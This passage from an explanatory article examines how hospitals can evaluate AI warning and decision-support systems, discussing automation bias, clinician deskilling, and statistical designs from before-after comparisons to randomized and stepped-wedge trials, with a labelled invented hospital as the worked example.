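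These clinicians accepted wrong advice more than twice as often as right advice (58% versus 22%), but the two percentages may not measure the same behavior. When Agweyu and colleagues re-examined the major safety concerns, they found that most were omissions, such as the model endorsing an unsuitable treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who changed nothing would then count as having followed harmful advice, while following beneficial advice usually required changing the plan. Some of the gap may therefore come from clinicians' reluctance to change what they had written, which is also a safety problem but is different from blind trust in the model.

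A later version of the software checked notes automatically and marked serious concerns in red. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel reviewed 1,000 of these red alerts from a randomized trial. It rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases (92%), neutral in 40 and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged 716 (72%) of their decisions about whether to follow the advice to be unjustified.

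Blind acceptance of unsafe advice accounts for at most 42 of the 716 unjustified decisions, because only 42 pieces of advice were unsafe. Outright rejection accounts for at most 232. Even if every rejection and every full acceptance was unjustified, that leaves 289 unjustified decisions in which the clinician followed part of the advice. The true number of these partly followed cases is probably higher, because it is hard to see why a panel would object to clinicians fully following safe advice.

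When advice has several parts, the sign-off should record a decision on each one, at least for the parts that could prevent serious harm. A clinician might correct a dose as the software suggested but not order the pregnancy test it recommended, and a log that records only "accepted" or "rejected" would not show this.

The 72% is also less certain than it looks. The panel knew what each clinician had decided before judging whether it was right. It worked from documents, so it may have missed good reasons that clinicians didn't record, such as a patient being unable to pay for a test. Clinicians in a related study said they lost confidence in the earlier version when it suggested drugs that were unavailable or not part of the local protocol. The review covered only red alerts, so it didn't include mistakes the software failed to mark.

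Still, the two Kenyan reviews are a strong reason to count rejected good advice as well as accepted bad advice. At the invented hospital, acting on a correct flag prevents a decline about one time in 20, because staff have already noticed half of these patients, while needless treatment harms one patient in 100. Under those assumptions, ignoring a correct flag does about five times as much harm as accepting a wrong one. A campaign to make doctors more skeptical could easily hurt patients if it led them to reject correct flags along with wrong ones.

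### What might help

Showing clinicians how reliable the advice is may help them catch errors. The 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 physicians trained to use AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a colored traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged across three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

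This is encouraging, but the score combines cases with right and wrong advice, and half of the advice was wrong. As an invented example, a cue might lead doctors to reject 20 more of every 100 pieces of wrong advice, but also five more of every 100 pieces of right advice. If half of the advice is wrong, doctors make 7.5 more correct decisions per 100. If only 8% is wrong, they make three fewer. The real cues may not have made anyone reject right advice. A hospital that wants to use them should measure how often doctors accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice, before and after adding the cues. It should also check whether the traffic light turns green when all the models make the same mistake.

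Explanations seem less promising as a safeguard. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, image-based explanations did not significantly protect clinicians from the biased AI. Sánchez argues that explanations produced after a prediction only approximate the model's calculation, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same result. A convincing explanation may therefore increase doctors' trust in wrong advice. Showing doctors something they can verify, such as the source of a recommendation or a missing input, is more useful.

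A hospital can also test its doctors with planted errors. Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose tests with incorrect advice as one of several safeguards, which they say still need testing. They suggest tracking how often clinicians agree with the errors and how long they take to verify the output. At the invented hospital, 40 doctors could each judge ten written cases based on old records, five with right advice and five with wrong advice. This would take about 20 hours of doctors' time and produce 200 answers to each kind of advice, enough to estimate the difference between the two acceptance rates to within about nine percentage points. A few cases in which the model misses a sick patient would test the opposite error.

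The hospital should plant errors only in written or simulated cases, and never send a false flag about a real patient, because it would take the doctor away from someone else and could lead to needless treatment. Doctors in these cases know they are being tested and have no other patients waiting, so the results are best for comparing designs, for example whether doctors reject more wrong advice when they record their own assessment first. Everett and colleagues compared doctors who made their assessment before seeing the advice with doctors who saw the advice first, but did not deliberately add errors to the advice.

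All the physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had taken the course, so the trial didn't measure whether it helped. As Sánchez points out, physicians without training might have done even worse. Until better evidence exists, a hospital can train staff on the errors it has found in its own model. A ward doctor will probably learn more from five of the model's actual flags that were caused by pain after surgery than from a general lecture on automation bias. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise for second-year medical students that combined a lecture with practice, using a purpose-built web application with an AI chatbot.

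If the hospital finds that doctors act on unwarranted flags almost as often as warranted ones, it should look at the cases before choosing a remedy. Most of the 72 unwarranted actions may come from night shifts, when one doctor covers several wards, and a traffic-light display won't fix that. Or most may come from a protocol that tells nurses to draw blood after every flag, which would leave doctors no real choice.

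### Loss of skill after long use

Doctors who use a model for years may become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths during the examination. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

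Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was used. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, leaving out the first 100 at each center so that endoscopists could get used to the software. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

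Budzyń and colleagues suggest that endoscopists became less motivated, focused and responsible when they worked without the software. The drop in the adenoma detection rate remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. More of the later patients were men, who have adenomas more often, and that difference alone should have raised the rate.

But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, and the centers used the freed capacity to examine more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Endoscopists may have spent less time on each patient, but the study has no data on how long they spent looking. The later patients may also have differed in ways that the adjustment didn't capture.

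The examinations with AI are a further reason for doubt. A meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, found that AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. The Polish centers started at 28.4%, so they might have expected about 36% with AI, but they found adenomas in only 25.3% of those examinations. Detection seems to have fallen even when endoscopists used the software. The software could have made them less attentive, but busier clinics or different patients would also explain the drop.

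A longer study found no loss of skill. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed one center for three years, with the software installed in half of the endoscopy units, and compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. In examinations without AI, endoscopists who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved over time, and the others stayed about the same. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring but notes that the study covered a single center, included no beginners and had developers of the software on its team.

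Three years is a better test of lasting skill than three months, and the Polish result has several other possible explanations. The evidence doesn't establish that AI causes experienced endoscopists to lose skill, though it doesn't rule out a drop in attention soon after the software is introduced. We also can't infer much from it about wards, since Sánchez searched four databases in 2026 and found no direct evidence on loss of skill outside colonoscopy.

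The Polish result would matter for evaluations even if the drop were temporary. If doctors who have used a model perform worse on days without it, comparing days with and without the advice makes the model look better than it is. The hospital should therefore keep a baseline from before anyone saw the advice. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that this problem inflated the measured benefit in earlier randomized trials of colonoscopy software.

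A hospital can check whether doctors are losing skill by including cases without the model's advice in its test sessions, once before launch and then every year. Five such cases for each of 40 doctors produce 200 answers a year. The margin of error for a change between two years is then eight or nine percentage points, so the test would miss a drop as small as the one in Poland. The review of patients who deteriorated without being flagged is a useful second check because it measures what staff notice on real wards.

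New doctors need separate attention because they may never have learned to find the sickest patient on the ward without a flag, and they have no performance from before the launch to compare with. The hospital can have them assess some patients before they see any flag or score, with a senior doctor checking their conclusions, so that they can still identify the sickest patients when the software is down.

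## Comparing outcomes with the baseline without randomization

Doctors may recognize every useful flag and still not help patients, for example because the treatment doesn't work. The hospital therefore has to compare patients' outcomes with the baseline. The question is what would have happened to the same patients without the advice. Nobody can observe that directly, because the woman on the surgical ward can't go through the same night both with a flag and without one. For a group of patients, the effect is:

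*effect = death rate with the advice − death rate the same patients would have had without it*

The hospital can count the outcome rate among patients treated with the AI predictions, but it has to use other patients to estimate what that rate would have been without the predictions. A simple before-and-after comparison uses the previous year's patients for this estimate.

Suppose that 12.0% of the invented hospital's flagged patients died in the year before the advice went live (288 of 2,400) and 10.5% died in the year after (252 of 2,400). Patients entered both groups by the same rule, when their score first crossed 15%. Something other than the advice probably contributed to the drop of 36 deaths, because the earlier estimate was that the advice prevents 18 declines a year, and not every decline is fatal. Chance alone could explain the difference, since its 95% confidence interval runs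 from a 3.3-point fall in the death rate to a 0.3-point rise. Including more patients would narrow that interval but wouldn't remove the other problems with comparing different years.

### What else changes between one year and the next

Deaths may have been falling for years because of better nursing, new drugs or earlier discharge. If so, they would probably have kept falling without the model, and anyone who simply compared deaths before and after its introduction would attribute the whole drop to the model.

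The mix of patients (the case mix) may also change. Suppose the sickest quarter of flagged patients in the first year had a death rate of 24% and the rest had 8%, which gives the overall rate of 12.0%. If a hospice opens nearby and patients that sick make up only a fifth of the group in the second year, the overall rate falls to 11.2%, even though both kinds of patients are as likely to die as before.

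Statistical adjustment for age and illness can correct for this, but only if staff record illness the same way in both years. Suppose the hospital's coders start recording more of each patient's chronic conditions. Patients then look sicker on paper, and the predicted death rate rises from 12% to 13%. If 12% still die, the hospital can report 8% fewer deaths than expected even though the actual death rate hasn't changed.

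An alert can change who gets a diagnosis. If 80 of 400 patients with recorded sepsis die, the death rate is 20%. Suppose a new sepsis alert leads doctors to diagnose 100 milder cases they would have missed before, and five of those patients die. The rate falls to 17% (85 of 500), even if the alert saved nobody. The hospital avoids this error by selecting patients by their score instead of their diagnosis.

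A comparison of deaths can also mislead if it counts only deaths in the hospital. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) compared 2,139 patients on two ward areas of a British hospital with 2,263 patients treated there after software began to relay abnormal vital signs to a rapid response team. Deaths fell from 173 (8.1%) to 147 (6.5%), while the number of patients with orders not to attempt resuscitation rose from 99 to 135. The later patients may have been sicker, which would make the fall in deaths more impressive. Or the team may have talked to more families about the end of life, and some patients may then have gone home to die. In that case, deaths in the hospital would fall without anyone living longer. Counting all deaths within 30 days of the flag, wherever they happen, avoids most of this problem.

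Hospitals also rarely change one thing at a time. According to Becker's Hospital Review, when RWJBarnabas Health began validating the Epic Deterioration Index in February 2023, it was still moving its hospitals to Epic's record system, a project due to finish in October 2024. A new record system can change how quickly nurses enter observations and how easily doctors find them. If a hospital uses its first months on such a system as the baseline, it may be comparing staff who are still learning the system with staff who are used to it.

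A hospital may also buy a model because it has just had a few bad months. The invented hospital flags 600 patients a quarter, and 72 of them die on average. By chance alone, about one quarter in 40 has 88 or more deaths. If the board buys the model after a quarter with 88 deaths and the next quarter is average, deaths fall by 18% even if the model has no effect. The protocol therefore fixes the baseline at the full 12 months before the launch, so that nobody can use only the quarter that prompted the purchase.

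These changes can also hide a real benefit. *Reduction in hospital-wide mortality after implementation of a rapid response team*, a 2011 study that did not involve AI, compared about 77,000 patients before a hospital introduced such a team with 79,000 afterward. Deaths fell from 15.5 to 13.7 per 1,000 discharges, or 139 fewer than expected. When the researchers adjusted for the trend in the three previous years, the estimate rose to 264. The later patients were also sicker by the hospital's own index, so the unadjusted comparison may have understated the benefit. The adjusted estimate is less certain, with a range of 2% to 31% fewer deaths, compared with 4% to 18% before adjustment.

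### Projecting the earlier trend

In an interrupted time series, the hospital measures the death rate every month, fits a line to the months before the launch and checks whether the later months depart from it:

*Yₜ = a + b·t + c·Lₜ + d·(t − T)·Lₜ*

Here *Yₜ* is the death rate in month *t*, *a* is the starting level, *b* is the monthly trend before the launch and *T* is the month of the launch. *L* is 0 before the launch and 1 afterward. The effect of the advice appears as a sudden change in level (*c*), a change in the monthly trend (*d*) or both.

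Suppose the invented hospital's death rate had already been falling by 0.05 percentage points a month. If that trend had continued for a year without the advice, the rate would have fallen by 0.6 points to 11.4%. The actual rate was 10.5%, so the estimated effect shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.9.

This comparison is valid only if the earlier trend would have continued without the model and nothing else changed at launch. If the hospital also hired six night nurses that month, the method can't separate their effect from the model's.

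The hospital also needs to know the earlier trend in the death rate, and 12 months of data are far too few to estimate it. With 200 flagged patients a month, chance variation gives the trend a margin of error of 0.38 points a month, many times the trend itself. Projected a year ahead, the margin becomes 4.5 points. With 36 earlier months, this margin falls to about 1.7 points, and the hospital can also compare each winter with other winters. It can get the extra months by running the locked model on old records, as it did to complete the baseline. But practice and patients may have changed over three years, in which case a straight line may fit the data badly.

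### Subtracting the change at a sister hospital

The invented hospital has a sister hospital of the same size that is still running the same model unseen. Its flagged patients enter the comparison by the same rule. Their death rate also fell, from 12.0% to 11.2%. A difference-in-differences analysis subtracts this change from the change at the hospital with the advice:

*effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)*

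*A* is the death rate at the hospital that went live, *B* is the rate at the sister hospital, and 0 and 1 stand for the years before and after the launch.

| Flagged patients who died | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented hospital (advice shown in the second year) | 12.0% | 10.5% | −1.5 points |
| Sister hospital (model unseen in both years) | 12.0% | 11.2% | −0.8 points |
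| Estimated effect | | | −0.7 points |

More than half of the apparent benefit has disappeared. The remaining 0.7 points correspond to 17 deaths prevented a year instead of 36. That is still a lot for advice that was supposed to prevent 18 declines.

The estimate is also very uncertain because it combines four death rates, each subject to chance. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* for the four groups), where *p* is the death rate and *n* is 2,400. That is about 2.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from 3.2 points fewer deaths to 1.8 points more. The advice could be doing anything from preventing 77 deaths a year to causing 43, so the hospital can't conclude that the model saves lives or that it failed.

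Even this interval is too narrow, because it accounts only for chance variation among individual patients. Hospitals also have good and bad years, for example when a ward loses three experienced nurses. If such events typically move each hospital's yearly death rate by half a point, independently of the other hospital's, the interval widens to between 3.9 points fewer deaths and 2.5 points more. Two years of data from two hospitals are not enough to measure the size of these swings, which would take a longer history or more hospitals.

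The main assumption is that without the advice, the two death rates would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. The hospital can check whether the rates rose and fell together in earlier years. It can also repeat the calculation as if the launch had happened a year earlier, and the result should be close to zero. Neither check rules out something new in the launch year, such as an outbreak at one hospital, so the team should ask the sister hospital what else it changed.

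Comparison wards in the same building are easier to find than a sister hospital, but doctors often work on several wards. If a doctor learns from the flags to take fast breathing seriously and does so on every ward, the comparison wards improve too, and the analysis understates the benefit.

### Going live in stages

Staff need a gradual rollout, so a health system with many hospitals can, at any point during it, compare outcomes at the hospitals already using the predictions with outcomes at those still waiting. Kaiser Permanente did this at 19 hospitals in Northern California between August 2016 and February 2019. Its Advance Alert Monitor sends alerts to specially trained remote nurses, who review the patient's record and pass their findings to the hospital's rapid response team. This is closer to advice-only use than automatic paging is, because a nurse looks at the case before the team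 hears about it.

Kaiser Permanente reports that 15,487 patients reached the alert threshold while the system was live, and another 28,462 would have triggered an alert if the system had been live. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) found that, after adjustment, the patients with live alerts were 16% less likely to die within 30 days than the others (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%).

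This is among the better evidence that a warning system can save lives. With 19 hospitals, one hospital's bad year matters much less, and because the launch dates differed, a single outside event is unlikely to explain the result. Deaths within 30 days are also hard to reclassify. But the launch dates weren't random. If the hospitals with the most motivated managers went first, they may have been improving anyway.

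Toward the end of a staged rollout, most patients with live alerts come from later years and most comparison patients from earlier ones, so a crude comparison of the two groups is partly another before-and-after study. The hospital system should compare patients treated in the same months. It should also compare newly live hospitals with those still waiting, not with those that went live long ago. If the benefit grows as staff gain experience, the older sites are still improving, and comparing against them makes the advice look less effective at the new sites.

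If the advice at the invented hospital worked as well as Kaiser's system, mortality would fall by 16% of 11.2%, or about 1.8 percentage points. The interval from the sister-hospital comparison includes both that reduction and no effect.

Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a smaller comparison of 2,740 patients in four units at The Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Care teams in some units received alerts, while alerts in the others were suppressed. Patients whose care team received the alerts were less likely to die within 30 days. All the patients were in the hospital during the same period, which avoids comparing different years. But with only four units, one excellent head nurse could produce much of the difference. The COVID-19 pandemic also ended the study early, so it was smaller than planned.

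### Comparing patients just above and just below the threshold

A hospital with no sister can compare its own patients on either side of the threshold. A patient whose risk peaks at 15.1% gets a flag, and one whose risk peaks at 14.9% does not. The two are almost equally ill, and a slightly different pulse reading could have reversed their positions. In a regression discontinuity analysis, the hospital fits one line to the outcomes of patients below the threshold and another to those of patients above it. The effect is the gap between the lines where they meet the threshold:

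*effect = (rate at the threshold on the line from above) − (rate at the threshold on the line from below)*

If the line for patients below the 15% risk threshold reaches a death rate of 8.0% at the threshold, and the line for patients above it starts at 7.2%, the flag's estimated effect is a 0.8 percentage point fall in the death rate. The lines are needed because sicker patients die more often, so comparing everyone above the threshold with everyone below it would make the flag appear to increase deaths.

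The method works only if the risk of death without a flag rises smoothly through the threshold. This assumption fails if the hospital uses the same cutoff for something else, such as assigning an extra nurse. It also fails if staff can manipulate the score, for example by measuring a pulse again to push a patient they are worried about over the threshold. If staff see scores of 14% and treat those patients as almost flagged, the difference in outcomes at the threshold shrinks and the analysis understates the benefit.

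The answer also applies only to patients near the threshold. Patients with a risk of 60% might gain more from a flag, or gain nothing because a nurse has already called the doctor.

The invented hospital has 1,200 patients a year with a predicted risk between 15% and 20%. Suppose another 800 have a risk between 10% and 15%. The height of a fitted line is much less certain at its end than in its middle, which roughly doubles the margin of error compared with a simple difference between two groups. The margin of error for deaths is then about five percentage points, so one year of data from one hospital is of little use.

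Gallo and colleagues used this method to evaluate the alert at Stanford's threshold of 65. Four general medical units introduced the alert one after another in 2021, and 9,938 patients stayed in them while it was active. The main analysis covered the 963 whose highest score was within seven points of the threshold. The outcome was an escalation, defined in advance as a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care, or a cardiac or respiratory arrest. At the threshold, the alert lowered the risk of an escalation by an estimated 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1).

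Gallo and colleagues tested the assumptions. Patients did not cluster on one side of 65, which would have suggested that someone was manipulating the scores, and age and other illnesses did not jump at the threshold. They also repeated the analysis with 1,731 patients whose scores nobody saw, from the same units before the launch and from other units. In these patients, the rate of escalations rose by an estimated 2.7 points at the threshold, with an interval from 3.7 points lower to 9.1 points higher. This makes it less likely that some feature of the score, or another hospital rule tied to 65, caused the fall.

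The estimate also depends on the range used around the threshold. A narrow range makes patients more alike but leaves fewer of them, while a wide one relies more on the assumption that the lines are straight. An automatic method chose 6.09 points, and Gallo and colleagues widened this to seven because one unusual data point below the threshold seemed to distort the estimate. This reduced the estimated benefit from 11.9 points to 10.4, so they did not pick the more favorable result. But the interval includes zero once the range exceeds nine points on either side.

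The true effect is probably smaller than 10.4 points. With so few patients near the threshold, only an estimate of about 9.6 points or more could have been statistically significant, and significant estimates from small studies tend to be inflated by chance. A hospital planning to copy Stanford shouldn't base its budget on a ten-point fall.

### When the alert itself changes the outcome

Stanford's result also depends on the definition of escalation. Two of the three events counted as escalations, a call to the rapid response team and a transfer to intensive care, are staff decisions, which the alert is meant to influence.

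Suppose 300 flagged patients at the invented hospital would normally need a rapid response call. With the advice, a ward doctor is already at the bedside for 60 of them and gives the treatment the team would have given. Calls fall by 20%, even if every patient recovers or dies as before. A nurse may also call the team sooner because of a flag, which raises the number of calls but may leave the patient better off.

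The evaluations at Stanford, Mount Sinai and RWJBarnabas all describe success, but the escalations moved in different directions.

| Hospital | Who receives the alert | Escalations | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Nurse and doctors, who hold a short meeting | 10.4 points lower near the threshold | No clear change |
| Mount Sinai | Nurses and doctors, or the rapid response team | Patients 43% more likely to have their care escalated | Fewer within 30 days |
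| RWJBarnabas | Rapid response team, paged automatically | Team calls rose from 25.3% to 37.5% of high-risk stays | Fell from 23.1% to 18.6% |

If RWJBarnabas had used Stanford's outcome, its system could have looked harmful, because the software itself calls the team. If Mount Sinai had judged its alerts by whether escalations fell, it would have recorded a failure. A hospital should therefore state in its protocol whether it wants more escalations or fewer. If the alert can directly produce or replace an escalation, the hospital should treat the number of escalations as a process measure and choose a different primary outcome. The invented hospital's primary outcome leaves out team calls but includes unplanned transfers to intensive care, so it has a milder version of the same problem.

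Stanford's results for the separate outcomes don't establish whether patients were better off. Transfers to intensive care fell by an estimated 7.5 points, and team calls and arrests combined fell by 4.1 points, but neither fall was statistically significant on its own. Fewer transfers may mean that early treatment worked, or that more patients decided against intensive care, since the checklist for the meeting includes talking to the family. Arrests would be stronger evidence because staff don't choose them, but Gallo and colleagues combined them with team calls.

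The estimated effect on deaths was a fall of 0.4 points, with an interval from a 6.4-point fall to a 5.6-point rise. Adding deaths to the main outcome shrank the estimated fall to 7.0 points, which was no longer significant. The study therefore supports only the claim that, near a score of 65, the alert and the meeting together probably reduced how often staff escalated care. It remains unclear whether they prevented any deaths.

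### Deaths at 11 New Jersey hospitals

The newer evaluation of the same index measured deaths and included far more patients. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports results for 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. The baseline group was patients whose scores nobody had acted on. The health system set the highest category to start at a score of 60, according to Becker's Hospital Review, and the software pages the rapid response team when a patient reaches it.

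The death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, or 4.5 percentage points, which is a 24% reduction in the odds of death (deaths divided by survivors). After the researchers adjusted for differences in patients' risk, the reduction in odds was 18%. Applied to the original death rate, that is a fall to about 19.8%, or 3.3 points. By this rough conversion, about a quarter of the unadjusted fall came from the later patients being less ill in ways the researchers could measure. They may also have been less ill in ways that nobody recorded.

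Better staffing or a new record system could also have lowered deaths throughout the hospitals. Evaluators can check for this by looking at patients whose scores stayed just below the threshold. These patients are in the same hospitals in the same years but don't trigger the automatic page, so they can serve as a comparison group, as the sister hospital did. If their adjusted death rate fell about as much, the warning system probably contributed little to the decline. RWJBarnabas Health's announcement gives death rates only for the high-risk patients, so readers can't rule out a general improvement from those figures alone.

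Even this check would be valid only if other improvements helped both groups equally. A new treatment for septic shock, for example, would mostly save patients above the threshold. Better end-of-life planning would also reduce hospital deaths mostly in that group, if some of the sickest patients then died at home. This could matter because RWJBarnabas Health counted deaths in the hospital.

The size of the effect is another reason for caution. Rapid response calls rose by 12.2 points and adjusted deaths fell by 3.3. If the additional calls account for the whole benefit, about one in four of them saved a life, which would be remarkable. The team may also have arrived earlier for patients who would have had a call anyway. The researchers partly credit staff education and greater awareness of patients at risk, so a hospital that buys the index but skips the training may see a smaller benefit.

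RWJBarnabas tested its approach at one hospital first and then introduced it rapidly at the other ten. A fast rollout brings any benefit to patients sooner, but it leaves few months in which the waiting hospitals can serve as a comparison. The eleven hospitals included two large academic centers, six community teaching hospitals and three community hospitals without teaching programs, according to *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* (Perry, 2026). This range is a strength because the result doesn't depend on the staff of one famous hospital, as Stanford's does.

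The two evaluations' results on deaths are compatible. Stanford had too few patients near the threshold to distinguish a fall of 3.3 points from no change, and its interval includes both. The evaluations also tested different ways of using the index. At RWJBarnabas, the software sent a team to the bedside without waiting for a clinician to decide, so this was not advice-only use. For a hospital choosing between the two, the RWJBarnabas result is more informative about deaths, although the reported fall comes from comparing two periods. Stanford's result better reflects use in which a flag only prompts a nurse and a doctor to talk. Neither shows that deaths would fall if the software sent its flags to a ward doctor for sign-off.

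### Comparing prompt answers with late ones

A hospital without a baseline may be tempted to compare patients whose flags staff answered quickly with patients whose flags they answered late or never. Johns Hopkins did this for its sepsis warning system in a study published in 2022. Among patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours were nearly 20% less likely to die than the others, after adjustment. This is the figure from the university's news release mentioned earlier.

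Staff don't answer alerts at random. They may respond fastest when the patient has a fever, low blood pressure and an obvious infection, because they know what to do. An older patient whose only sign is confusion may wait longer, and may also be more likely to die, because the infection is harder to find and treat.

The invented hospital could get the same result even if the flag helped nobody. Suppose 1,500 of its flagged patients have a clear problem and 9.6% of them die, while the other 900 have an unclear problem and 16% of them die. Doctors respond promptly to 80% of the clear cases and 40% of the unclear ones.

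| | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt answer | 1,560 | 173 | 11.1% |
| Late or no answer | 840 | 115 | 13.7% |
| All flagged patients | 2,400 | 288 | 12.0% |

Patients who get a prompt answer are 19% less likely to die, even though the speed of the answer makes no difference to anyone. The bias can also make prompt answers appear to increase deaths, if doctors respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death.

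The Johns Hopkins researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, which removes some of this bias. But adjustment works only for what is in the record. A doctor at the bedside may also respond faster after noticing that a patient looks gray or can't finish a sentence. Staffing matters too, because a ward with enough nurses answers alerts sooner and also gives better care in other ways.

The comparison doesn't measure what the system added, because every patient in it had an alert. The finding is still consistent with the system saving lives, since early antibiotics help many patients with sepsis.

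The hospital should keep every flagged patient in the main analysis, whether or not anyone answered the flag, and compare them with all patients treated without the advice who would have been flagged. Gallo and colleagues did this at Stanford, and kept some patients who should not have received the alert because they were receiving only comfort care. Including them probably made the measured benefit smaller, but removing patients according to what staff did after the alert could have biased the result in either direction.

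To find out whether answering flags faster improves outcomes, the hospital can group flags by something that delays the doctor but is unrelated to the flagged patient, such as an emergency on another ward. Patients flagged during the emergency should be about as ill as those flagged an hour earlier. But the emergency may also take nurses away, so the doctor's delay might not be the only difference between the two groups.

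## Randomizing who receives the advice

Emergencies elsewhere in the hospital delay some answers almost by chance, but a hospital can instead randomize deliberately. When a patient's risk first crosses 15%, the software randomly decides whether to show the flag or store it unseen, as in the silent run, with half of the patients in each group. On average, the two groups contain equal shares of patients who look gray or whose ward is short of nurses, even if nobody records these things. Both groups also come from the same months, so a new hospice or a change in coding affects them equally.

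The hospital should randomize who receives the advice before showing it to everyone, because staff rarely give up a tool they rely on. As with the silent run, hiding flags is defensible only while nobody knows whether they help.

If the trial counts as research, the ethics board also has to decide whether patients must consent, and boards have reached different decisions. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* lists one Taiwanese trial of AI-read electrocardiograms that obtained patients' consent and another, with 43,234 patients, for which the board waived consent.

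### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose the invented hospital wants to detect a fall in deaths among flagged patients from 12.0% to 10.5%, the difference it saw between two years. If the advice really has that effect, the hospital wants an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. This chance is the trial's power. The number of patients in each group is then:

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

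Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the death rates without and with the advice, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. The calculation is 7.84 × (0.1056 + 0.0940) / 0.000225, or about 7,000 patients per group. The two groups together need 14,000 flagged patients, and the hospital has 2,400 a year, so the trial would take nearly six years.

Detecting a smaller effect takes a far larger trial, because halving the difference between the death rates roughly quadruples *n*. If the advice prevents 18 declines a year, as estimated earlier, it lowers the rate of decline among flagged patients from 20% to 19.25%. Detecting that difference would take 44,000 patients per group, or almost 37 years.

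### Patients, clinicians, wards or the order of launch

Randomizing patients needs the fewest people, but the same doctors treat both groups. What they learn from the flags also helps patients whose flags stay hidden, so the trial can understate the benefit, as with comparison wards in the same building. The trial can also overstate the benefit if doctors take a missing flag as reassurance, because patients in the comparison group are then worse off than they would be without the software. The hospital can check for this by comparing that group's outcomes with those from the silent run.

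Randomizing clinicians keeps doctors in the comparison group from seeing the AI's flags, although they can still learn of them when colleagues talk or hand over patients. This design suits clinics, where one person usually handles the whole visit, better than wards, where a patient may see four doctors in two days.

Randomizing wards or hospitals separates the groups better but needs many more patients. Patients on the same ward share its staff and habits, so their outcomes resemble each other, and each additional patient adds less information. The intracluster correlation (ρ) measures this resemblance as the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between groups. With *m* patients in each group, the trial has to multiply its size by the design effect:

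*design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ*

For groups of 100 patients and a correlation of 0.01, this factor is 1 + 99 × 0.01, or 1.99, so even this small correlation nearly doubles the number of patients the trial needs.

| What the trial randomizes | Chance that the comparison group learns from the advice | Flagged patients needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | High, because the same doctors treat both groups | 7,000 |
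| Clinicians with 100 flagged patients each | Moderate, because colleagues talk and share patients | 14,000 |
| Wards with 400 flagged patients each | Moderate if doctors work on several wards | 35,000 |
| Hospitals with 2,400 flagged patients each | Low | 175,000 |
| Order in which wards go live | Moderate until a ward's turn comes | Depends on the number of steps and how steady each ward's death rate is |

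The table uses one correlation throughout, although the real correlation differs between doctors, wards and hospitals. At a correlation of 0.01, a group counts for at most 100 independent patients, however many it treats, so recruiting more hospitals helps much more than running the trial longer at the same ones.

Learning between groups also increases the number of patients a trial needs. If the comparison group picks up a share *c* of the benefit, the trial needs 1/(1 − *c*)² times as many patients to detect the remaining difference. That factor reaches two when *c* is about 30%. Below that share, randomizing patients still requires fewer patients than randomizing clinicians with 100 patients each, though the trial will underestimate the effect.

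When a hospital can't train every ward at once, it can draw lots for the order of launch. This is called a stepped-wedge trial. *Process Evaluation of an Effective Multifaceted Quality Improvement Intervention* describes one that an Australian team completed in 2018 for a stroke-care program without AI. Each hospital received two workshops and two months of support. In a stepped-wedge trial, every ward eventually gets the advice, and managers can't go first just because they are the most enthusiastic, as they might have done in Kaiser Permanente's rollout. The analysis still has to compare wards in the same months, as in any staged rollout. With very few wards, drawing lots does little to make the groups comparable. If a hospital has six wards and starts with three, there is a one in 20 chance that the lottery picks the best three.

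### When one hospital is too small

Running the trial jointly at several hospitals is the most direct remedy. Ten hospitals like the invented one would see 14,000 flagged patients in seven months, enough for the patient-level trial. Randomizing doctors instead would take about 20 months at seven hospitals with 40 doctors each. In either trial, the hospitals would have to use the same model version, threshold and definition of the outcome.

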